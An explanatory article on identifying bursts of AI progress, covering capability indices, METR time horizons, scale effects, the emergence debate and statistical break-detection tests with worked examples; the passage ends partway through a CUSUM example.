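# Acceleration and bursts in AI progress: how to identify periods of rapid advance

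## What counts as a burst of progress

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is growth in what AI systems can do. Researchers track it through test scores, the length of the tasks that systems can finish, and economic figures such as revenue. A burst is a limited period in which progress is faster than in a stated earlier period, by more than noise would explain. Forecasters, regulators and investors would like to recognise bursts early, but this is difficult because the strongest models are released a few months apart and each adds only one uncertain measurement.

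On 7 April 2026, for example, the AI developer Anthropic published a description of a new language model, Claude Mythos Preview. In the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic claimed "a striking leap" in scores on many tests. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd estimated that the model represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own index of test results. He took acceleration seriously as an explanation, but found it less plausible than a fluke or an unusually large increase in the computing power used for training, which would bring later capabilities forward without raising the pace afterwards.

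Claude Mythos scored 83.1% on a well-known cybersecurity test, against 66.6% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote that the difference looked like "solid incremental progress". *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis in the newsletter Point Estimate, found that the score was almost exactly on the line predicted from earlier results, but that the other cybersecurity tests had too few data to rule out a lead of several months.

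Newport and Point Estimate used the same score. Newport subtracted one model's result from another's, which gives the size of the difference but doesn't show whether progress was fast. A gain of sixteen points in two months may be fast or slow, depending on how far scores usually move in that time. Point Estimate compared the score with a prediction. Much of the disagreement about bursts arises because people make no comparison of this kind or choose different ones.

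### Benchmarks, frontiers and trends

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Once models score near the maximum, the benchmark no longer separates them, which researchers call saturation. Someone then writes a harder benchmark, but its scores can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this leaves no continuous set of scores for drawing a long-term trend line.

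Two measures are meant to avoid this problem. For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the research organisation Epoch AI estimates a single score for each model from many benchmarks. The nonprofit METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task.

The frontier is the best result that any model has achieved up to a given date, so a weaker release does not lower it. A trend is a line fitted through such results over time, and its slope is the pace. The pace depends on whose results are included. Anthropic's version of the ECI, the AECI, includes internal benchmarks and is not comparable with the public scores. On that index, Mythos was well ahead of the company's earlier models. Outsiders who converted the figures to Epoch's scale to compare Mythos with other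 companies' models found it roughly on the existing trend. Todd suggests that both could be right, because Anthropic had been lagging on the index and may simply have caught up. A developer can speed up relative to its own earlier models while the frontier of the whole field advances at the same pace as before.

A reasoning model is a language model that its developer has trained, largely by reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers), to work through a problem at length before it answers. Epoch AI noted that the rise of these models roughly coincided with faster progress on the ECI in 2024, so they often come up in discussions of changes in pace.

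### Level jumps and slope changes

Suppose that an index of AI capability has risen by a steady 10 points a year. A level jump occurs if a single advance adds an extra 5 points and the old pace then resumes. A slope change occurs if the pace rises to 20 points a year and stays there, without any sudden jump.

| Months later | Old trend | Level jump of 5 points | New pace of 20 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
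| 0 | 100 | 105 | 100 |
| 6 | 105 | 110 | 110 |
| 12 | 110 | 115 | 120 |
| 24 | 120 | 125 | 140 |

At six months both series stand at 110, five points above the old line. If the only new data point is a model released that month, even an exact measurement can't tell them apart. Later data can, because after two years the jump still adds only 5 points to the old line, while the slope change adds 20. But at twelve months the two series differ by only 5 points, which is less than the uncertainty in real scores. Epoch AI, for example, gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro about 154 points on the ECI, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4.

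If the pace of 20 lasts six months and then drops back to 10, the index reaches 110 at six months and 115 at twelve, the same values as after a jump. A burst that has ended therefore looks like a step in the later data alone. A slope change that is still going on looks the same as a burst that has not ended yet.

Jumps and slope changes can also happen together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions of later scores on three of four measures. The reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast.

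Dividing the size of a jump by the yearly pace before it converts the jump into years of earlier progress. For example, a jump of 5 points after a pace of 10 points a year equals half a year of earlier progress. Years are easier to understand than index points, which mean nothing to most people, and they allow a rough comparison between measures with different scales.

The breakpoint is the date at which the fitted trend may change slope. The natural summary of a slope change is the slope ratio, which is the pace after the breakpoint divided by the pace before it. In the invented series, the ratio is 20 divided by 10, or 2.

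Slope ratios are very unreliable over short periods because they depend heavily on where the breakpoint is placed. Suppose the index follows the old trend of 10 points a year for almost six months, and then a model with the extra 5 points is released at month six. Measured from month zero, the frontier has gained 10 points in half a year, which is a pace of 20 a year and a ratio of 2. With the breakpoint at month three, the gain is 7.5 points in a quarter of a year and the ratio is 3. With the breakpoint at month five, the ratio is 7. In every case the model makes the same jump, equal to half a year of progress at the old rate.

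Todd's "6 months of progress in only 2" implies a pace three times the old one, but that ratio depends on the length of the period measured. At the old pace, two months would have brought two months of progress, so the unexpected gain is four months. If the same gain were spread over six months, there would be ten months of progress in six, and the ratio would fall to about 1.7.

A longer stretch of data is harder to distort in this way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out seven months after Mythos and used Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR put the slope ratio for Anthropic's scores at 1.9, with the breakpoint in October 2025. The 95% interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8.

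The extra data bore directly on whether progress had jumped once or its slope had changed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), the blogger thezvi granted that Anthropic's public models alone were consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but argued that the scores of unreleased models ruled this out. If he is right, the public data that people outside the company had been arguing over for months could not have settled the question.

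### Clusters of breakthroughs

People also use "burst" to mean a cluster of breakthroughs, a short period in which progress on many separate tasks runs ahead of each task's own trend. A single index can completely hide how broad the progress is. For example, the average of ten benchmarks rises by 5 points whether each one rises by 5 or one rises by 50 and the other nine don't change.

AI has made rapid progress on single tasks before. Second Thoughts gives the example of an observer in 2013, who might have extrapolated speech recognition scores to 2015 but could not have foreseen the rise in reading comprehension after 2016.

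More recent evidence points to acceleration in some fields, which is more than a single advance but less than a general one. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, which draw heavily on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, and developers have focused their training on them. A single straight line, with no acceleration, best fitted scores on WeirdML V2, which allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, so it could have missed a modest change of pace. Even so, a speed-up in programming and mathematics is weak evidence of one in AI as a whole.

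### Why the scale decides the verdict

On an ordinary, or linear, scale, each step of the same length adds the same amount, so the distance from 1 hour to 2 is the same as the distance from 15 to 16. On a logarithmic scale, each step of the same length multiplies by the same amount, so the distance from 1 hour to 2 is the same as the distance from 8 to 16.

A quantity that doubles every six months might run 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. It grows by 1, 2, 4 and then 8, so its curve steepens on an ordinary scale. On a logarithmic scale the same numbers lie on a straight line, because the doubling time is constant. For such a quantity, a faster pace means a shorter doubling time, which makes the line on the logarithmic scale steeper. If the doubling time falls from six months to three, the slope doubles, giving a slope ratio of 2.

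METR's time horizons show a burst of progress if growth is counted in minutes, but not if it is counted in doublings. Second Thoughts reports that GPT-2 (2019) managed tasks of about two seconds, GPT-4, some four years later, tasks of about five minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after roughly two more years, tasks of about 50 minutes. The horizon therefore grew by about 5 minutes in the first four years and 45 minutes in the next two, which makes the later pace about eighteen times the earlier one. But it doubled about 7.2 times in the first period and 3.3 times in the second, so the pace was nearly constant, at about 1.8 doublings a year and then 1.7.

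The logarithmic scale is the more sensible default for the time horizon. Epoch AI fitted lines to the logarithms of the horizons, so doubling at a steady rate did not count as acceleration, and it still found a speed-up in the data from 2023 onwards.

A logarithmic chart can hide acceleration, though, because large differences in growth rate appear as small differences in slope. Todd notes that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies looks close to a straight line on such a chart, yet he finds growth of 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in early 2026. The doubling time therefore fell from about seven months to about four.

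A gain in a percentage score can also look small or large depending on how it is expressed. The rise from 66.6% to 83.1% that Newport called incremental is 16.5 points, but it also cut failures by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. Both descriptions are correct, but neither shows how much better the model had become at finding weaknesses in software.

Gary Marcus raised a more basic objection in *The latest AI scaling graph*, during a similar argument a year earlier. In April 2025, METR added OpenAI's new models o3 and o4-mini to its graph and found faster improvement than it had reported in March. Marcus praised the care that went into the tasks but rejected the vertical axis, which measures a problem's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to solve it. Changing the scale does not answer that objection. If human time is a poor measure of difficulty, a straight line or a sharp bend may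 reveal little about the pace of AI progress.

### What a claim of a burst has to state

Every claim of a burst needs a measure, a baseline period, a breakpoint and a null model. The baseline period is the earlier stretch of data with which the later pace is compared. The choice of baseline can determine whether the later pace counts as a burst. For example, a pace of 20 points a year is double a baseline of 10, but only a third above a baseline of 15. METR raised this concern about its own estimate, warning that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Extending the baseline further back could make it fairer, but Epoch AI urges caution with ECI estimates from before 2023.

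A null model describes how the data would look if the pace had not changed. The simplest is a straight line, which must include some scatter because even on a steady trend some AI models land above the line and some below. A more demanding null model also allows an occasional jump in level. Under that model, a single strong release such as Mythos is hardly evidence that the slope has changed, and most of the evidence would come from the next one or two large releases, which Todd proposed to watch.

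The remaining steps have a fixed order. The first is to find a measure whose scale stays the same over time, because a test for a change of pace is worthless without one. The second is to run that test, and the third, if it finds a burst, is to ask whether the burst will last.

1. Decide what would count as a burst: a level jump, a slope change or a cluster.
2. Choose a measure whose pace is comparable over the whole record, and a scale to go with it.
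3. Test whether a trend with a breakpoint describes the data better than the null model does.
4. Rule out noise and changes in the measurement itself.
5. Check whether other tasks sped up in the same period, and whether economic data did.
6. Judge whether whatever caused the faster pace can continue.

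## Choosing a measure whose pace can be compared over time

The score on a single benchmark is the easiest measure of AI progress to find, but it rises at an uneven pace even when ability grows steadily. Scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so they rise slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top.

The logit is a convenient unit for showing this. It is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, so a 50% chance (even odds) is 0 logits, and each extra logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Suppose that each year's best model is exactly one logit better than the last:

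| Year | Ability relative to the benchmark (logits) | Score | Gain over the previous year (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 5% | |
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 7 |
| 2 | −1 | 27% | 15 |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 23 |
| 4 | 1 | 73% | 23 |
| 5 | 2 | 88% | 15 |
| 6 | 3 | 95% | 7 |

Ability grew at the same pace throughout, but the score rose three times as fast in the third year as in the first, and by the sixth year its growth had slowed to the first-year pace. Someone who saw only the first half of the scores would report a burst, or a slowdown if they saw only the second half.

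Converting the scores back into logits would straighten the line, but works well only in the middle of the range. Going from 50% to 51% is a gain of 0.04 logits, while going from 98% to 99% is a gain of 0.7, so near the top a few lucky answers can look like months of progress. Also, if 2% of the official answers are wrong, even a perfect model scores only 98%. At the bottom, a model that guesses at random on four-option questions gets about 25%. Epoch AI has pointed out that models now pass through the useful middle of a benchmark's range very quickly.

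Benchmarks also differ in how steeply scores rise with ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML (programming) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles). When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. If ECI rose by a steady 10 points a year, models would take about three and a half years to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and a little over one year on ARC-AGI. Several benchmarks may therefore saturate quickly in a row only because the newer ones are steep, even if progress hasn't sped up.

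### How the ECI joins benchmarks together

The ECI gets around the short range of each benchmark by linking many of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the statistical model behind it. Each AI model has one number for its capability (C), and each benchmark has a difficulty (D) and a steepness (a):

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The steepness determines how quickly the score moves away from 50% as the gap between capability and difficulty grows. Psychologists use nearly the same equation, under the name item response theory, to compare students who took different exams.

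To see how the linking works, suppose two hypothetical benchmarks both have a steepness of 1, and the old one has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 50% on the old benchmark, so its capability is 0. Model B scores 88% on it, so its capability is 2. B also scores 27% on the new benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must be 3. Model C has never taken the old benchmark but scores 73% on the new one, so its capability is 4. C is therefore four units ahead of A. They have no benchmark in common, so they can be compared only because B took both.

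With real data, the steepness of each benchmark is unknown too. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their program searches for the combination of capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduces those scores. It doesn't use the models' release dates, so it assumes no trend over time.

The scores alone don't determine the scale. The predicted scores stay the same if 100 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all of these are doubled and every steepness is halved. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense language understanding, to 0 and its steepness to 1. On that scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the frontier rises by about 0.55 a year. For the published index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet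 at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A slope ratio is the same on either scale, because changing units multiplies the pace before and after the breakpoint by the same factor.

Early scores are uncertain because few models like B link them to later ones. Ho and colleagues had only a handful of models from 2019 to 2023, so their main analysis starts in 2023. When they added the earlier data, the average pace fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was also nearly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had been less impressed by it. Sparse early data may partly explain this result. If the early years serve as the baseline period, any error in their scores directly affects the slope ratio. A commenter on the launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, argued that leaving out the older models was a mistake because extending the index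 back through benchmarks that are now saturated would have shown whether the method can cope when today's benchmarks saturate.

On the newest benchmarks, most models still score near the bottom of the curve, where a large difference in capability barely changes the score. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks as a result. Epoch AI now includes a model in the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

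### How METR measures a time horizon

The ECI infers a benchmark's difficulty from AI models' results, whereas METR bases a task's difficulty on how long people need to complete it. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced METR's method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed a later version with 228 tasks.

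The tasks are mostly software jobs that a program can score automatically. Software engineers make timed attempts at each task, typically about four, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts (an average that suits quantities varying by multiples). For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's figure instead. Each AI model then makes several attempts at the same tasks, but the time it takes doesn't count.

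For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the successes and failures:

log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(human time)

Stronger models have a higher α, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate the log-odds are zero, so the time horizon is the task length at which log₂(human time) equals α/β. For example, if time is measured in minutes, a model with an α of 6 and a β of 1 has a horizon of 2⁶, or 64 minutes. It succeeds on 88% of 16-minute tasks, 73% of 32-minute tasks and 27% of 128-minute tasks.

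The same model's 80% horizon is only about 24 minutes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) draws attention to this gap between the 50% and 80% horizons in METR's results, which is important for anyone who needs reliable work but matters less for measuring pace. If β is the same for every model, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so both double at the same rate. In nearly all of Nguyen and Fithian's tests, a common β predicted results on unseen tasks better than a separate β for each model.

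Time horizons and the ECI are based on formulas of the same form. If h is the horizon and t is the human time, METR's formula becomes β(log₂ h − log₂ t), which matches the ECI's a(C − D), with the logarithm of the horizon as capability and the logarithm of human time as difficulty. Ho and colleagues could predict the logarithm of METR's horizons fairly well from their capability scores, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). By their conversion, the usual yearly gain of 0.55 units multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6, so steady gains in the capability score correspond to exponential growth in the horizon.

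### The missing unit

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI scale as linear. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150, and a change in slope should indicate faster or slower progress. "Twice as fast" has a clear meaning only if the scale is linear. But unlike length or weight, AI capability has no natural unit that anyone could use to check this.

If the index reads 100, 110, 120, 140 and 160 in successive years, the slope ratio is 2. If every point above 120 is instead counted as half a point, the series becomes 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140, and the burst disappears, although every model keeps its rank. Benchmarks used only on models above 120 still fit as well, because doubling their steepness cancels out the change. Only results from benchmarks used on models from both sides of 120 can show which version is right, and only if every benchmark follows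 the same S-shaped curve. There is no obvious reason why science questions, programming tasks and writing exercises should all do so.

Ho and colleagues tried a different curve, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores about equally well. This suggests the general upward trend doesn't depend on the exact curve. It is weaker evidence about the spacing between models, because two curves can fit the same scores but place the models at different distances from each other.

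There is direct evidence that the spacing of time horizons is uneven. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relationship from data instead, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In all twelve of their tests, their models also predicted results on unseen tasks better than a version that kept METR's assumption. Frontier models crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, around the time growth seemed to speed up.

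This doesn't show that the speed-up is an artifact. After rescaling, the horizons from the straight-line formula are almost identical to the ability scores that Nguyen and Fithian estimated from each model's results on all the tasks. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of ability on these tasks even where it doesn't measure task length well. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

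The ECI and the time horizon may both have started rising faster in 2024 because of the same flaw. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and other multi-step work appeared at about the same time as the reasoning models, which are good at that kind of work. More than half of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list date from 2024 or 2025. If the mix of tests shifts towards the strengths of the newest models, their index scores will rise faster even if AI in general does not improve any faster.

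This could happen because a single number doesn't fully describe capability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) separates the same kind of data into four abilities, including one for agentic work (carrying out tasks over many steps) and one for the older question-and-answer tests. An index that combines such different abilities into one score is sensitive to how many tests of each kind it contains.

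METR's task suite also joins single-step tasks that take people a few seconds to longer tasks with many steps. If a model's reliability on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its score on single-step tasks rises by five points, but its score on ten-step tasks rises from 35% to 60%. If longer tasks separate models more sharply in this way, progress could appear to accelerate as soon as the best models move on to them. The two measures would then share a distortion, so their agreement would be much weaker evidence than it looks.

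This is still a hypothesis, but researchers could test it by refitting the ECI with other curves, or by scoring each model only on benchmarks older than the model. If the speed-up disappeared, that would be strong evidence of an artefact. A speed-up that remained would still be open to some doubt, because each new fit would also have to assume a scale. Simulations could show how much the curves would have to differ between benchmarks to produce a false doubling of the pace. If real benchmarks differ far less than that, the objection is much weaker.

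Even if the tests have shifted towards reasoning, this may not be a distortion. Multi-step reasoning may account for a growing share of what makes advanced systems useful, and if so, an index that gives it more weight is tracking the ability people care about. Whether the shift counts as a distortion depends on what "AI capability" should mean, which is a judgement that refitting the index cannot settle.

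The objection mainly weakens claims about precise ratios and barely affects rankings. Whether progress sped up by a factor of 1.5 or 2 may well depend on the scale. A large change is much harder to dismiss if it appears on several scales built in different ways, and on tasks that stayed the same throughout.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued about whether sudden progress was real or a product of the measurement. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, and that further growth might bring more of them. They compared models by size rather than date, but developers kept building larger models, so a jump with size would also appear as a jump over time.

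Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might be a mirage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument that the sharp jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, while underlying measures, such as the probability that a model gives to each correct piece of text, improve smoothly. As with tasks that have many steps, steady progress on each part looks like a sudden breakthrough when only fully correct answers count. A model that gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right half the time gets the whole answer right about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per digit it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time.

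The later survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) supports the argument for some abilities but not all, since smoother scoring removes only some of the jumps. In some cases, training runs that differ only in their random starting point fall into two groups, while the average over many runs changes gradually.

Not every jump is a mirage created by the scoring. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the usual type of network behind language models, can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. But the problem is artificial, and it doesn't show that the jumps people had noticed in large commercial models had the same cause.

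Some of the disagreement was about what "emergence" means. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that most of the roughly 100 papers reviewed by Berti and colleagues equate it with abilities appearing suddenly. The paper argues for separating emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence, which it defines as solving a wide range of problems with compact general concepts. Only the sudden appearance of abilities matters for measuring pace.

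A jump on an all-or-nothing benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a burst until someone has checked a measure that gives partial credit. But the all-or-nothing measure is sometimes the better one. A program with one fatal error is useless to most people, so a gradual decline in errors can make a system useful quite suddenly, even though the pace of the underlying progress has not changed.

### What to look for in a measure

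The first requirement is a range wide enough that the weakest model of the baseline period and the strongest model after the breakpoint both score well away from the floor and the ceiling. Few single benchmarks are wide enough for more than a year or two. METR's tasks cover a far wider range, from seconds to about 30 hours of human work, but the strongest models are now close to the top of it.

The tasks and how they are run also need to stay the same. Many of the scores in the ECI come from outside sources that give different models different prompts, tools or amounts of computing time. Epoch AI also recalculates the whole index when new data come in, which can shift the scores of old models. An analyst should take every score from the same edition, because comparing last year's published figure with today's could show a small change of pace that didn't happen.

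Overlap matters more than the number of scores. Ten new models tested only on new benchmarks do little to connect the present with the baseline period. Running a few older models on the new benchmarks would help much more, provided they don't all score zero. So would running newer models on older benchmarks they haven't yet saturated. These results would also help show whether the newer benchmarks measure the same ability as the older ones.

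Developers may train their models for the benchmarks they advertise. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks on which the major companies had published results with those on which they had not. Measured capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to two or three months of progress, but a random division of the benchmarks could easily have produced a gap that large.

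Relevance to real work is the hardest requirement to meet. The time a task takes humans is a good predictor of AI success on METR's software tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian cite other research in which it was a poor predictor, on video understanding and on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR's tasks are also unusually tidy, even for software. Second Thoughts notes that they come with unambiguous instructions and don't require dealing with other people. METR rated the messiness of its longer tasks on a scale from 0 to 16. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Progress could therefore accelerate on every task in the suite without accelerating on work that messy. Revenue covers messier work and has a natural unit, but it also depends on prices and on how quickly customers adopt the technology.

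## Testing whether the pace has changed

A test for a change of pace fits two models to the same data, one with a constant pace and one with a changing pace. The second model has more adjustable parameters, so it always fits at least as well. The test therefore has to check whether the improvement in fit is larger than chance would explain.

An invented series of ten results, one per period, is short enough to work through by hand:

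| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 15 | 18 | 23 | 26 |

### One line or two

The best single line through these points rises by 2.9 per period. It is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, as a straight line through an accelerating series usually is. Its squared errors add up to 22.1.

If we split the series after the fifth point and fit a separate line to each half, the early line rises by 2.0 per period, the late line rises by 4.0, and the squared error falls to 2.0. But two lines have four coefficients (a level and a slope each), while one line has only two, so we would expect some of that improvement even if the pace had not changed.

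The Chow test allows for this. As van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, explains, it dates from 1960 and applies when the date of the possible break is known in advance. It divides the improvement per extra coefficient by the remaining error per spare data point:

F = ((22.1 − 2.0) / 2) / (2.0 / 6) ≈ 30

The 6 is the ten data points minus the four coefficients. If nothing had changed, and if the noise were independent from point to point, normally distributed and equally large throughout, F would exceed 5.1 only 5% of the time. A value of 30 or more would occur less than once in a thousand series.

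The test lets both the level and the slope change, so a jump in level alone can produce a large F. To tell whether the slope has changed, the two slopes have to be compared directly. Here they differ by 2.0 with a standard error of 0.26, which is far more than noise would explain. Halfway between the fifth and sixth points, the early line is at 8.8 and the late line is at 8.4, so there is no sign of a jump.

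The slope ratio is 4.0 divided by 2.0, or 2.0. Each slope has a standard error of 0.18, which gives the ratio a rough 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.5. An exact formula for ratios gives 1.6 to 2.6. The data show clearly that the pace rose, but the new pace could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.5 times the old one.

The interval is much wider soon after a break. If the points are evenly spaced, the variance of the estimated slope is roughly inversely proportional to the cube of the number of points. With three points after the break instead of five, and the same slope and noise, the interval would run from about 1.2 to 2.8.

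### Charging for extra coefficients

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is another way to compare the fits. It adds a charge for each coefficient to a measure of the error, and the description with the lowest total wins:

BIC = n × ln(squared error / n) + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of data points and k the number of coefficients. The single line scores 12.5 and the two lines score −6.9, or −4.6 if the break date is included as a fifth coefficient because someone had to choose it. A difference of more than 10 usually counts as very strong evidence, and the difference here is at least 17.

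Unlike the Chow test, the BIC can compare models that aren't special cases of one another, such as a broken line and a smooth curve. But it doesn't come with a false-alarm rate, and its derivation assumes a long series. Statisticians also disagree about how large the penalty for a break date should be, and some set it higher than the penalty for an ordinary coefficient.

### When the data choose the date

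The split after the fifth point was specified in advance. In practice, analysts often test the date where a chart seems to bend. The table shows the result for every split that leaves at least three points on each side.

| Points before the split | Slopes | Slope ratio | Squared error | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 and 3.5 | 2.3 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 1.9 and 3.8 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 18.3 |
| 5 | 2.0 and 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 30.1 |
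| 6 | 2.0 and 3.8 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 37.9 |
| 7 | 2.4 and 4.0 | 1.7 | 6.5 | 7.2 |

A search would place the split after the sixth point, not the fifth. The resulting fit is slightly different, with a jump of about 2 points (one period of earlier progress) and a slope ratio of 1.9. Ten data points are too few to determine which fit is right. If the two lines have to meet, the best fit bends at time 4.7, and the slopes are again 2.0 and 4.0.

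All five values of F also exceed 5.1, so an analyst who tested only the date of a famous release could get a significant result even if the pace had changed two periods earlier or later.

The critical value of 5.1 no longer applies after a search, because each date has its own chance of producing a high F by luck and the search keeps the highest. A crude correction is to divide the permitted 5% false-positive rate by the five dates, which leaves 1% for each and raises the critical value to 10.9. This is stricter than necessary, since neighbouring splits share most of their data and tend to produce high F values together. The invented series still passes easily.

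Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, worked out how the largest statistic behaves when nothing has changed. Andrews (2003), a corrigendum, gives more accurate critical values. For a test of two coefficients, the 5% critical value is 5.97 if the only candidate is the midpoint of the record. It rises to 10.34 if the break may fall anywhere in the middle 40%, 11.72 for the middle 70% and 12.80 for the middle 90%. Most of the increase comes from going from a single candidate to the middle 40%, and widening the search further adds less.

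These figures are for F multiplied by the number of coefficients tested. For the middle 70%, the critical value of F itself is therefore about 5.9, compared with 3.0 for a fixed date. The figures also assume a long series. With ten points, even the fixed-date value is 5.1. Records of AI progress are short, so it is safer to simulate many series with no change and see how large the highest F gets.

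Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, points out that Andrews also assumes the explanatory variables are stationary, meaning that their statistical behaviour stays the same over time. A fitted trend violates this assumption because its explanatory variable is the date, which only increases. Simulation avoids this problem too.

Instead of taking the highest F, a test can use the average over all dates. According to the manual for the statistics program Stata, such tests have much more power, and an average test is the best choice when the change is small. They don't rely on a single best date, so they are less useful for finding when the pace changed.

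### Recent breaks and repeated breaks

The usual search covers only the middle 70% of the record, because the statistic is unreliable near the ends. With three years of data, the search leaves out the most recent five months, which is a serious limitation for anyone trying to recognise a burst early.

Van Norden describes a later test by Andrews for breaks near the end of a record. It compares how far the latest results miss the trend with the misses in earlier stretches of the same length. If the latest misses are unusually large, something has probably changed. But they can also be large just because results have become more scattered, which could easily happen in AI if developers started releasing more varied models.

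Van Norden applied this test to Canadian labour productivity, using the figures as Statistics Canada published them each quarter from 1990 to 2009. Evidence of a break in the trend appeared several times and often vanished. A shift that looked significant in 2001 had disappeared by early 2002, and one from 2006 was gone within a year. Some of these reversals came from revisions to old data and some from new data, both of which also happen with the ECI.

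A burst that has ended has two breaks, one where the pace rises and one where it falls back. Bai and Perron (1998), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, developed the standard method for finding several breaks at unknown dates. It chooses the dates that give the smallest total squared error.

Trying every combination of breaks would take too long for a long series, so the method first calculates the error of a line fitted to every stretch of consecutive points. The ten-point series has 45 stretches of two or more points. An algorithm then finds the way to divide the series into a given number of stretches that has the smallest total error. According to the 1995 working paper, the number of stretches grows only with the square of the number of observations, however many breaks there are.

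To decide how many breaks to keep, the analyst tests one break against none, then two against one, and stops when another break no longer improves the fit enough. In the invented series, fitting three lines instead of two, each to at least three points, lowers the squared error from 1.6 to 1.0. The F statistic for the second break is about 1.3, which is below even the critical value for a break whose date is known in advance, so the analyst keeps only one break.

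The theory assumes many observations around each break, but a frontier series may gain only a handful of records in a year. A burst lasting nine months might then contain three or four points, too few to estimate its slope with any confidence, let alone the dates it began and ended.

### Watching for a change as results arrive

The tests described so far are designed for a finished record. Someone who repeats a Chow test after every release risks another false alarm each time. Methods for live monitoring account for this repeated testing in their rule for declaring a change.

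Factories have long used the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, to detect when a machine drifts out of adjustment. The method adds up deviations from normal, subtracting a small allowance each time, and resets the total to zero whenever it would turn negative. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* recommends an allowance of half the shift the user wants to detect, measured in standard deviations.

A test for a change of pace uses the gains from one period to the next. In the invented series these are 2, 1, 3, 2, 2, 5, 3, 5 and 3. Suppose the normal gain is 2, with a standard deviation of 1, and the test is meant to detect a rise to 4. The allowance is then 1. The total stays at zero up to time 5, rises to 2 at time 6, stays there at time 7 and reaches 4 at time 8.

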